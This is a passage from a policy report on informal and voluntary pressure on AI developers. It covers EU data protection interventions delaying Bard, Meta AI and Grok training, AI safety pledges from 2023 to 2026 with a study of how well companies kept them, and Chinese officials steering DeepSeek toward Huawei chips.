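OpenAI has also found other suppliers. It signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon six days after the restructuring. Microsoft has diversified too. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) describes Microsoft's strategy of mixing its own models with those of outside companies, and reports a $3.2 billion quarterly gain on its stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

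A break would still be expensive for both companies. Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of its revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, points out that this is more than Microsoft earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) adds that at the end of that quarter Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24 per cent and OpenAI still owed it $7.2 billion in unpaid bills for earlier transactions, which is not extra revenue. Microsoft could still press OpenAI by demanding prompt payment or offering more time to pay. But OpenAI is now one of its largest customers and can take new business elsewhere, and Microsoft's shareholders would notice if OpenAI stopped growing.

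## European data protection authorities and the delayed launches of Bard and Meta AI

European data protection authorities can put pressure on AI developers because they enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, and can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Google delayed Bard in Europe in 2023 and Meta delayed Meta AI there in 2024, each after hearing from one of these authorities, though neither company was ordered to wait.

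That authority was Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). It handles complaints, investigates possible breaches and advises companies on new products. It is also the lead authority for companies whose main European establishment is in Ireland, so these companies deal mostly with the DPC over their use of data across the EU. Google, Meta, Apple and LinkedIn all put their European headquarters in Ireland, which PPC Land, a trade news site, attributes to Irish corporate taxes. Much of the DPC's work with these companies is informal. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 352 supervisory engagements with technology companies that year, 200 of which the DPC started itself.

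### Bard in the summer of 2023

In May 2023 Google extended its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries, none of them in the EU, as 9to5Google reported. That month it also told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to launch Bard in the EU in June. The DPC replied with detailed questions. On 13 June Politico reported that the launch, planned for that week, had been postponed. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner at the DPC, said his office had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, according to Silicon Republic. The GDPR requires companies to write such an assessment before using personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk.

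Doyle later said in The Irish Times (2023) that the DPC sent its questions "and Google paused the launch". On this account, Google decided for itself that launching without answering would be unwise. A letter that Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sent to Google on 15 June gives an idea of what such questions involve. The ICO (2023) asked for copies of any impact assessment for Bard or for PaLM 2, its underlying language model, and listed further points for Google to answer. Bard was already open to the British public, so the letter could not delay its launch there.

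Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, about four weeks late. It had added clearer notices about how it used and stored data, and it now let users refuse to have reviewers read their conversations. Fortune (2023), citing Reuters, also mentions a way to opt out of data collection. Google promised to send the DPC a report after three months. Doyle credited his office with the changes, while Google's product lead for Bard spoke of having "proactively engaged" with regulators. The July release also brought Bard to more than 40 languages, so translation may account for some of the delay, but Google had been ready to launch in June.

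### Meta's pause, June 2024 to May 2025

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its large language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Users had until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*. In early June noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to authorities in 11 countries. It argued that Meta needed users' consent and claimed that the plan covered non-public data going back to 2007, SpaceDaily reported. Meta and the DPC both described the plan as limited to public content.

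On 14 June Meta announced that it would wait. Foo, in *Meta pauses AI models launch in Europe due to Irish request*, quotes the company saying that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had asked it to delay on behalf of the other European authorities. Meta also put off the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI. The DPC's three-sentence statement that day, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), welcomes Meta's "decision" but mentions no request, reason or end date. However, the DPC's annual report for 2025 confirms that Meta paused "having agreed to the DPC's original request", so both sides acknowledge the request and its effect, which is rare for informal pressure. The ICO had made a separate request about British users, and its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI with* (2024) openly calls it a request "to pause and review".

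The pause lasted much longer than Google's because the European authorities had not agreed on how the GDPR applied to training. In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which includes the national authorities, for a formal opinion. The board issued general criteria in December. Meta sent the DPC revised documents in February 2025 and planned to start training on 27 May, 11 months after the original opt-out deadline.

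The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed in the meantime. Meta gave users more notice and a simpler objection form that worked inside its apps and throughout Europe. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's output. The DPC required a report on whether these safeguards worked. It did not approve the training or find it lawful, and says it never does so in these engagements.

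### What the formal route added

A year earlier, on 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had formally ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Italy could act alone over ChatGPT because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, and so had no lead authority. WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) summarises the reasons for the order, which included unlawful use of personal data, the lack of any system to keep children out, and a bug that had shown some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI had 20 days to report on its compliance. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

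On 11 April the Garante set the terms for lifting the order, which Garante's *ChatGPT* lays out with dates:

- by 30 April, a clear notice about data use, tools for correcting or erasing false personal information, a way to object to training, and a new legal basis for that training;
- by 15 May, a public information campaign in the Italian media;
- by 31 May, a plan for verifying users' ages, with the system itself in place by 30 September.

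OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April after making changes, including adding an opt-out form for people across the EU (IAPP, *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*). The formal order had kept ChatGPT out of Italy for four weeks, about as long as the DPC's questions kept Bard out of the EU.

A regulator can go to court when a company refuses an informal request, as the DPC did in the Grok case. On 7 May 2024 X, Elon Musk's social network, began using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. The DPC said in court that X had refused requests to stop or to defer the next version of Grok, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). On 8 August the DPC applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it seek an urgent order to suspend processing and which it had never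 used before. X called the proposed orders "draconian" and denied breaking the law, but agreed the same day to suspend use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it made that commitment permanent and said it had deleted the data.

| Case | Reasons given in public | Deadline | Way to contest it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | An official's remarks to the press | None | Launch anyway and risk formal action | About four weeks' delay |
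| Meta's training | None from the DPC when the pause began | None | Train anyway and risk formal action | 11 months' delay |
| ChatGPT in Italy | A written order naming suspected breaches | 20 days to reply, then dated conditions | Appeal to a court | Four weeks offline |
| Grok | The DPC's claims in open court | Court hearings | Argue the case before a judge | Deletion of 12 weeks of data |

On the urgency of the Grok case, the judge observed that X had introduced its safeguards months after the processing began (quoted in Data Protection Commission, 2024). A company that breaks an undertaking to a court can be punished for contempt, whereas Meta could have ended its pause simply by announcing it.

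Even so, neither formal case produced a lasting judgment on whether the training was lawful. The High Court proceedings ended with X's undertaking. In Italy, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but Judge Damiana Colla of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on appeal on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land, she did so on jurisdictional grounds. The DPC had recognised a new Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment in February 2024, and the court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to the DPC. The court examined one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not rule on the alleged violations.

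The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the fine against OpenAI was the only final GDPR penalty in Europe over the launch of generative AI. The paper argues that the informal engagement with Meta and the temporary order against ChatGPT changed more in practice than the fine did, but that neither made clear to other companies what the law requires. The right of appeal protected OpenAI from an authority that the court found had lost its jurisdiction, but it also left the people whose data OpenAI had used without a ruling.

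### Effects outside Europe and on safety

There is little sign that either request changed how the companies trained models for the rest of the world. Bard stayed online in more than 180 countries while the DPC waited for answers, and the changes Doyle described were to notices and user controls. GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models* reports that the DPC later opened a formal inquiry into whether PaLM 2 complied with the GDPR, so the summer's exchange had evidently not settled the DPC's questions about the underlying model.

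Meta AI was already running in more than a dozen countries when Meta paused in Europe, according to Mobile World Live's *Meta Platforms AI for Europe plan hit by setback*. Less than six weeks later, on 23 July 2024, Meta released its next model, Llama 3.1, so doing without European posts did not stop its main line of models. The 2025 conditions could have effects outside Europe, because filtering the European posts used in training affects the model wherever people use it. It is unclear whether Meta applied the same filters to posts from other regions.

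A GDPR impact assessment examines what a company does with people's data and how that could harm them. It does not test whether a model can help someone write malware or deceive its developers, so these delays are not safety gains in themselves. Output filters may make a model less likely to repeat a private person's details, but this benefit is narrow, and the DPC has published no measurement of it. In May 2025, the DPC expected Meta's report on the safeguards that October. The DPC said in its annual report that Meta's report is instead due once the company has completed a training run with European data.

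A delay helps safety if the developer uses the time to find and fix problems. Google's documented changes took a month and would have changed Bard's answers little. Italy's demand for age checks on ChatGPT was probably more directly relevant to safety than anything the DPC obtained from Google, because it concerned who could use the system.

### Meta's complaint and noyb's reply

Meta called the DPC's request "a step backwards for European innovation" and for competition in AI. It said it had already incorporated regulators' feedback, that the authorities had known of its plans since March, and that without local data it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". The complaint about timing has some merit, since the request came less than two weeks before the opt-out deadline and three months after Meta had disclosed its plan. The claim that it could not launch without European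 posts looks weaker in hindsight, because Meta began rolling out Meta AI in Europe in March 2025, two months before training on those posts was due to start.

Meta had a better argument about rivals, though it could not have known this in June 2024. X kept training Grok on Europeans' posts for almost seven weeks after Meta stopped. During that time, Meta was at a disadvantage because it had agreed to a request and X had refused. The DPC's court action removed most of X's advantage, but only because the DPC was willing to use a power for the first time.

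Max Schrems, noyb's chairman, attributed the pause to his group's complaints. He also warned that Meta had not changed its privacy policy, so nothing legally bound it to the pause, and that the complaints still needed a decision. From noyb's point of view, informal engagement is a problem because it lets the DPC avoid deciding. PPC Land quotes the group's claim that the DPC has "de facto not enforced the GDPR against US Big Tech" and that companies have paid only 0.6 per cent of the fines it has announced. Much of the unpaid money is tied up in appeals, which the DPC does not control. Still, the criticism explains why a privacy group might prefer a ruling to a pause, even if the ruling takes longer.

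### Requests in 2025 and 2026

Most of the DPC's later engagements led to product changes but no known delay. In March 2025, LinkedIn told the DPC that it would start training on European members' data in November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the range of data and the period it covered, and added filters for sensitive material such as trade union content. The DPC then saw no need to intervene further for the time being. In February 2025, OpenAI told the DPC about ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a restaurant table. OpenAI demonstrated the system's safeguards, rewrote its notices to users and launched in the EU that July.

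In September 2026 the DPC published a review of its work on about 180 AI products between 2021 and 2025. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of launches in 2024 and 2025 received recommendations and 95 per cent went ahead without a delay due to the DPC. If the 95 per cent figure applies to all 180 products, the DPC delayed about nine, and Bard and Meta's training are unusual cases. But the figure comes from the DPC and would miss any product that a company held back before contacting the regulator. A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026) adds that the DPC now considers at least eight weeks' notice necessary and may ask for a pause if a company's documents assert compliance without evidence. Companies that schedule those eight weeks in advance will not be counted as delayed.

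The closest recent parallel to the Meta request came in November 2026 and again involved X. In late October, X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had begun collecting data about third parties for training, such as holiday photos that a user's friend had shared. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, citing Politico Europe, reports that the DPC asked X to stop and that X confirmed it had.

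X had refused a similar request in 2024. By 2026 it had seen the DPC go to court, and it faced formal inquiries into Grok's training on public posts, opened in April 2025, and into sexualised images made with Grok (The News International, *Ireland launches probe into Musk's Grok AI over sexualized content*, 2026). The *p* in the compliance condition had probably risen. X may also have given up little by complying, since it had only a few weeks of this data to lose, but it has not explained its decision. The DPC was still establishing what had happened, and was talking to another company, which it did not name, about similar plans.

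## Safety pledges made at governments' request, 2023 to 2026

Governments have also publicly asked groups of AI developers for general promises about safety, whereas Ireland's regulator dealt with one company at a time, mostly in private, about a particular product. Developers made the three main sets of promises at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again on 29 September 2026.

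### How a promise becomes pressure

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce eight promises. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the official fact sheet, names all seven and states that the administration was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action". A company that declined would have been left off a published list of responsible firms and might have faced new rules anyway.

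The list of names matters because the threatened law would apply to the whole industry. One company's signature hardly changes the odds that the law passes, so each company might prefer to let others sign. Once the government publishes the names, refusing embarrasses a company. In the compliance condition, that embarrassment adds a private loss to *L*, and the pledge's vague wording keeps *c*, the cost of agreeing, close to zero.

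Keeping a promise can be much harder than signing it, for example if a company has to delay a launch until a safety report is ready. By then, the pressure to comply depends on whether the government still intends to legislate. Other industries have made similar bargains. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* gives three reasons why Japanese companies kept to nonbinding climate targets: the threat of a tax or emissions trading, their cooperative relationship with the Keidanren business federation, and a sense of social responsibility. Cordes describes how European Union officials reserved the right to propose a law if carmakers missed their promised emission cuts. Until they proposed one, a carmaker that fell short risked only its public image.

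### What the companies promised

In 2023 the companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on the systems' abilities and limits. They did not promise to hold back a model that did badly in testing. The July version of the pledge covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that trailed its rivals could release a new model that the pledge did not cover. The September version covered models more powerful than the same company's best existing one. According to Mondaq's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, the companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

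Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains the strongest promise of the three pledges. Each company would publish a safety framework that set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below them, it would not develop or deploy the model "at all". But each company set its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had reached them, and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

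The 2026 document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, fits on one page. Its signatories agreed to four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes:

- internal controls on dangerous capabilities and on models that hack into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
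- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The last two go further than the earlier pledges, which did not commit companies to an outside audit of their safeguards or give a board committee this task. The accord appears weaker on disclosure, since the reports go to directors.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
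|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first, more by February 2025 | 6 |
| Testing | Internal and external, before release | Risk assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Internal controls, checked by an outside auditor |
| Disclosure | Public reports on capabilities, limits and uses | A public safety framework and an account of outsiders' role in assessing risk | Reports to a board committee |
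| Stopping | No promise | No development or deployment if risks stay above the company's thresholds | No promise reported |
| Penalty for breach | None | None | None |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names others who attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Both companies had signed the two earlier pledges. When a company attends without signing, it weakens the effect of a published list, because the photographs still show the company as part of the event.

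A company that breaks its pledge may still be liable under existing law. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* argues that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a broken public promise as deception. The FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer, so vague wording is not a complete defence. It has brought hundreds of deception cases over privacy policies, though it settled most of them. A case would be easier to bring against a company that falsely claimed to have run a test than against one that promised to "prioritize" research.

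### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the pledge's wording, and scored all 16 signatories on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

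The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The paper gives two averages for this promise, 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, both lower than for any other area. The gap matches the difference in Palantir's score, which is zero in the text and full marks in the tables. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws scored next lowest, at 34.4 per cent.

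Companies averaged only about 35 per cent for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies whose published tests covered every type of risk named in the pledge. They were also the only two credited with sharing non-public information with the US government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The highest average, 92.2 per cent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but companies that made no such products received those points automatically.

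A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company could have done the work privately, and it has good reason not to publish details of how it guards its weights. Most of the promises did not require publication. So the scores probably understate what companies did, especially on security.

It is also hard to know how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the promises better. If so, *c* was near zero for much of what those companies promised, and their high scores are weak evidence of pressure. Company scores from before July 2023 would help to settle this, but the study has none.

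At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model was ready for full production. But Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, TIME reported. Google published the card 22 days after the release, with a brief section on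 safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compare the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's earlier promises. In 2023 the company agreed to publish reports on major new models, including the results of safety evaluations. In Seoul it agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risk. Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model.

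On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by PauseAI, a campaign group. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers. Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It told TIME that the testers included UK AISI and three private firms, but UK AISI had received the model only after its release.

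PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of the Seoul promise on risk assessment and of breaking the promise to explain outsiders' role. The second charge is much stronger, because Google left a direct question about government testing unanswered for almost five months. On the first charge, Google said it had tested the model before release, and neither pledge set a deadline for publishing a report, so lateness alone is hard to call a breach.

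The parliamentarians had little leverage beyond publicity. Peter Kyle, the technology minister, had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" developers to share safety tests, but the government had since delayed its plans to regulate AI. The letter led Google to name testers and to admit when UK AISI got access, but Google's reported reply contained no timetable for future reports.

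Other developers also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, 22 days after launch, and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". At the end of August 2025, xAI still had no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Whether a promise applies depends on labels such as "experimental" and "frontier", which are chosen by the company that made the promise.

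Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown. The threat of legislation had also receded. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "pro-growth AI policies" should take priority over safety. In the compliance condition, stronger rivalry raises *c* and a less likely law lowers *p*. Both changed at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the order of events which mattered more.

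### Trump's accord and his refusal to slow down

President Donald Trump backed the 2026 accord but opposed any slowdown. On 26 September, three days before the signing, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. At the signing he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to pace their new models, Trump blamed "negative forces" for such concerns.

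A company can follow both messages as long as its audits do not delay it. But if an auditor finds a serious fault a week before a launch, the accord commits the company to fixing it, while the president has said that second place is worthless. Trump did not ask any particular company in these remarks to release anything sooner, so any pressure toward speed was general, and its effect on a given launch is very hard to trace.

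Trump also removed the threat of regulation that had stood behind the 2023 pledge. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that he had ruled out federal regulation of AI, even though some industry leaders had recently asked for it. His executive order of June 2026 had made government review of new models voluntary. Companies that want regulation presumably want it to bind their rivals too, which a promise cannot do. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a signatory that neglects it risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of the president's goodwill.

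On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael of the defence department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Trump said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI and would deal with companies, consumers and religious groups, among others. El Cronista found nothing in the early announcements that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord. Trump had also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without naming members or explaining how it would work.

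The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. By December 2026, the accord's only documented results were a signed page and a task force with leaders and an assignment. It is unclear whether any of the six companies had appointed an auditor or a board committee under the accord by then. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", but also that the group would study existing law and what Congress could do.

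### Whether pledges lead to laws or delay them

Supporters of pledges see them as drafts of later laws. Mondaq's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* quotes the companies' 2023 text, which described its promises as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Critics think governments use pledges to delay legislation while companies stay free to do as they like. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation".

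California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, is good evidence for the supporters. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do, and developers can be fined for breaking the law. They must also publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Those two duties cover almost exactly what Google's critics had complained about that year. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also commits its signatories to a safety framework. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traced the required contents of such frameworks to the code and to SB 53.

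European institutions were already negotiating the AI Act when Biden announced the first pledges, so the pledges provided at most a template for some of the Act's requirements.

Lawmakers have adopted developers' promises to disclose information more fully than their promise to stop. A comparison published in March 2025 found that company policies contain conditions for halting development and deployment (METR, 2025), and the EU code has developers decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires developers to publish their thresholds but sets none at which they must stop. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the promise to pause in its safety policy, which suggests that the norm of stopping is still weak even among companies that adopted it early.

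Events in Washington fit the critics' view better. Biden issued his executive order in October 2023 and Trump revoked it in January 2025, while the companies' promises stayed in place. Congress did not pass the legislation that Biden said he would pursue. But in the summer of 2023 Congress was still gathering information and was not close to passing an AI law, according to Mondaq, so the pledge probably did not displace one. The British delay was also reportedly due to a wish to align with the Trump administration's hands-off approach.

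Pledges seem to have shaped laws mainly where legislatures were already willing to act. With federal regulation ruled out, a state would probably be the first to write the accord's provisions on outside auditors and board committees into American law, if any legislature does.

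## Chinese officials' guidance on which chips developers use

Chinese officials have informally pressed AI developers to use chips from Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, and to avoid buying from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips. This pressure affects how much computing power developers have and what they can do with it.

### How officials give guidance

Chinese officials often tell companies what they want without publishing anything. People in Chinese finance call this "window guidance", a term that first described central banks' unwritten advice to commercial banks about lending. An official summons or telephones executives, explains what the government would prefer, and may put nothing in writing.

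Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* carries a Reuters account of such meetings. On 13 January 2026 officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training models, unless necessary. The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the restriction was a formal ban or a temporary measure. One person briefed on the matter called it "basically a ban for now". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) adds that officials did not define "necessary", which left them room to relax the policy later.

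A company has good reason to treat such advice as an instruction. The Chinese state can affect its bank loans, public contracts, electricity supply and operating licences, so refusing could have serious consequences that are hard to predict. When the advice is vague, a cautious company will avoid anything officials might object to. The company also can't easily challenge the advice in court, because a 2018 interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court excludes administrative guidance from administrative lawsuits on the ground that it isn't binding.

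In the same week as the January meetings, officials also told customs agents that H200 chips could not enter China. This went beyond informal pressure, because companies cannot refuse to comply when customs blocks their chips.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of a hedge fund that had a stock of powerful Nvidia processors, according to Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI*. In January 2025 it released R1, a cheap reasoning model that performed about as well as its American rivals. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that, after the release, officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. The newspaper cited three unnamed sources, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

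DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips and ran into persistent technical problems. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* recounts that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. R2 missed its planned May 2025 launch.

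The accounts differ on when officials made the request. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) places it after the United States banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, while the other reports place it after R1's release in January. The earlier date fits better with a failed attempt that delayed a launch in May. If the later date is right, DeepSeek had just lost its supply of H20s and would have had its own reason to try Huawei.

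None of these reports mentions a threat, or a penalty when DeepSeek returned to Nvidia. The compliance condition can still explain why DeepSeek followed the advice for serving but abandoned it for training. The cost of complying, *c*, was modest for serving because the Ascend chips could handle it. For training, *c* was the loss of the company's next main model. Officials who wanted China to have strong AI companies would also have gained little by punishing DeepSeek for a technical failure.

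### Why training is harder than serving

Training a large model uses thousands of chips together for weeks. At each step, the chips work on different parts of the data or the model and exchange their results, so the rest have to wait for the slowest chip. Serving the trained model to users takes far fewer chips per copy, and if a chip fails, the developer can send the user's question to another copy.

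Instability therefore does much more damage in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chip fails once in five years on average. A cluster of 2,000 chips would have a failure about every 22 hours. If each chip failed once a year, the cluster would have a failure about every four hours. After each failure, engineers would have to find the fault and restart training from the last saved copy of the model.

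The links between chips are another obstacle. Many recent models, including DeepSeek's, consist partly of small networks called experts. The model sends each fragment of text to a few of these experts, which sit on different chips, so the chips constantly pass data to one another. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a way to hide this traffic by moving one group of data while the chips calculate with another. The traffic then causes no delay if

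*F*/*B* ≤ *W*/*D*

where *F* is the number of calculations a chip can do per second, *B* is the number of bytes its links can carry per second, *W* is the number of calculations in a piece of work, and *D* is the number of bytes that the work moves. For the larger V4 model, *W*/*D* is 6,144 calculations per byte. A chip that does 800 trillion calculations per second would need links of about 130 gigabytes per second. With slower links, it would spend part of its time waiting.

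DeepSeek tested this method on Nvidia and Ascend chips and reports that it made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. So good software can make up for some of the weakness in a chip's links, but someone has to write it for each type of chip. DeepSeek published only the version for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

Software was the third obstacle. Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, and Nvidia's tools for running them are mature. On Huawei's Ascend chips, the company's CANN platform has to provide the basic operations, the compiler and the communication between chips, and another layer translates PyTorch's operations for CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, replaces large parts of the original and supports only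 some of the features available on Nvidia chips. Ascend does better in serving than in training, so software gaps were probably a bigger problem in training.

Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described these problems to the Financial Times as "growing pains" and expected Huawei to overcome them in time. Other Chinese developers have reported successes, including Zhipu, which said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei chips.

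### Other explanations for R2's delay

In June 2025, seven weeks before the Financial Times published its story, The Information gave two different reasons for the delay. According to TechNode's summary (2025), it reported that US export restrictions had made H20 chips scarce and that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, was dissatisfied with R2's performance. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) adds that labelling the training data took longer than planned.

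These explanations are compatible. Failed training runs could be one reason Liang was unhappy with the model, and DeepSeek would have recovered from them faster with more Nvidia chips. The H20 shortage also affected customers, many of whom ran R1 on that chip, so a popular new model might have been hard to serve. The failed training on Ascend is the best-documented link between official guidance and the delay, but the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has shown how many weeks the failures added.

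DeepSeek did not release its next generation, V4, until 24 April 2026. Ascend explains at most part of that gap, since V4 was a different and larger project. DeepSeek had also released an update, V3.1, in August 2025. It trained V3.1 with an 8-bit number format that it said suited a coming generation of Chinese chips, so the wish to use domestic hardware was already affecting how it designed models.

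### Guidance against buying Nvidia chips

Officials gave broader guidance on Nvidia's chips from the summer of 2025. The United States had just let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television on 15 July that the US did not sell China even its "third-best" chips, and that Beijing then moved to restrict purchases. According to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), officials had warned companies against the H20 by mid-August over security and quality concerns. Companies that still wanted the chip had to justify their orders.

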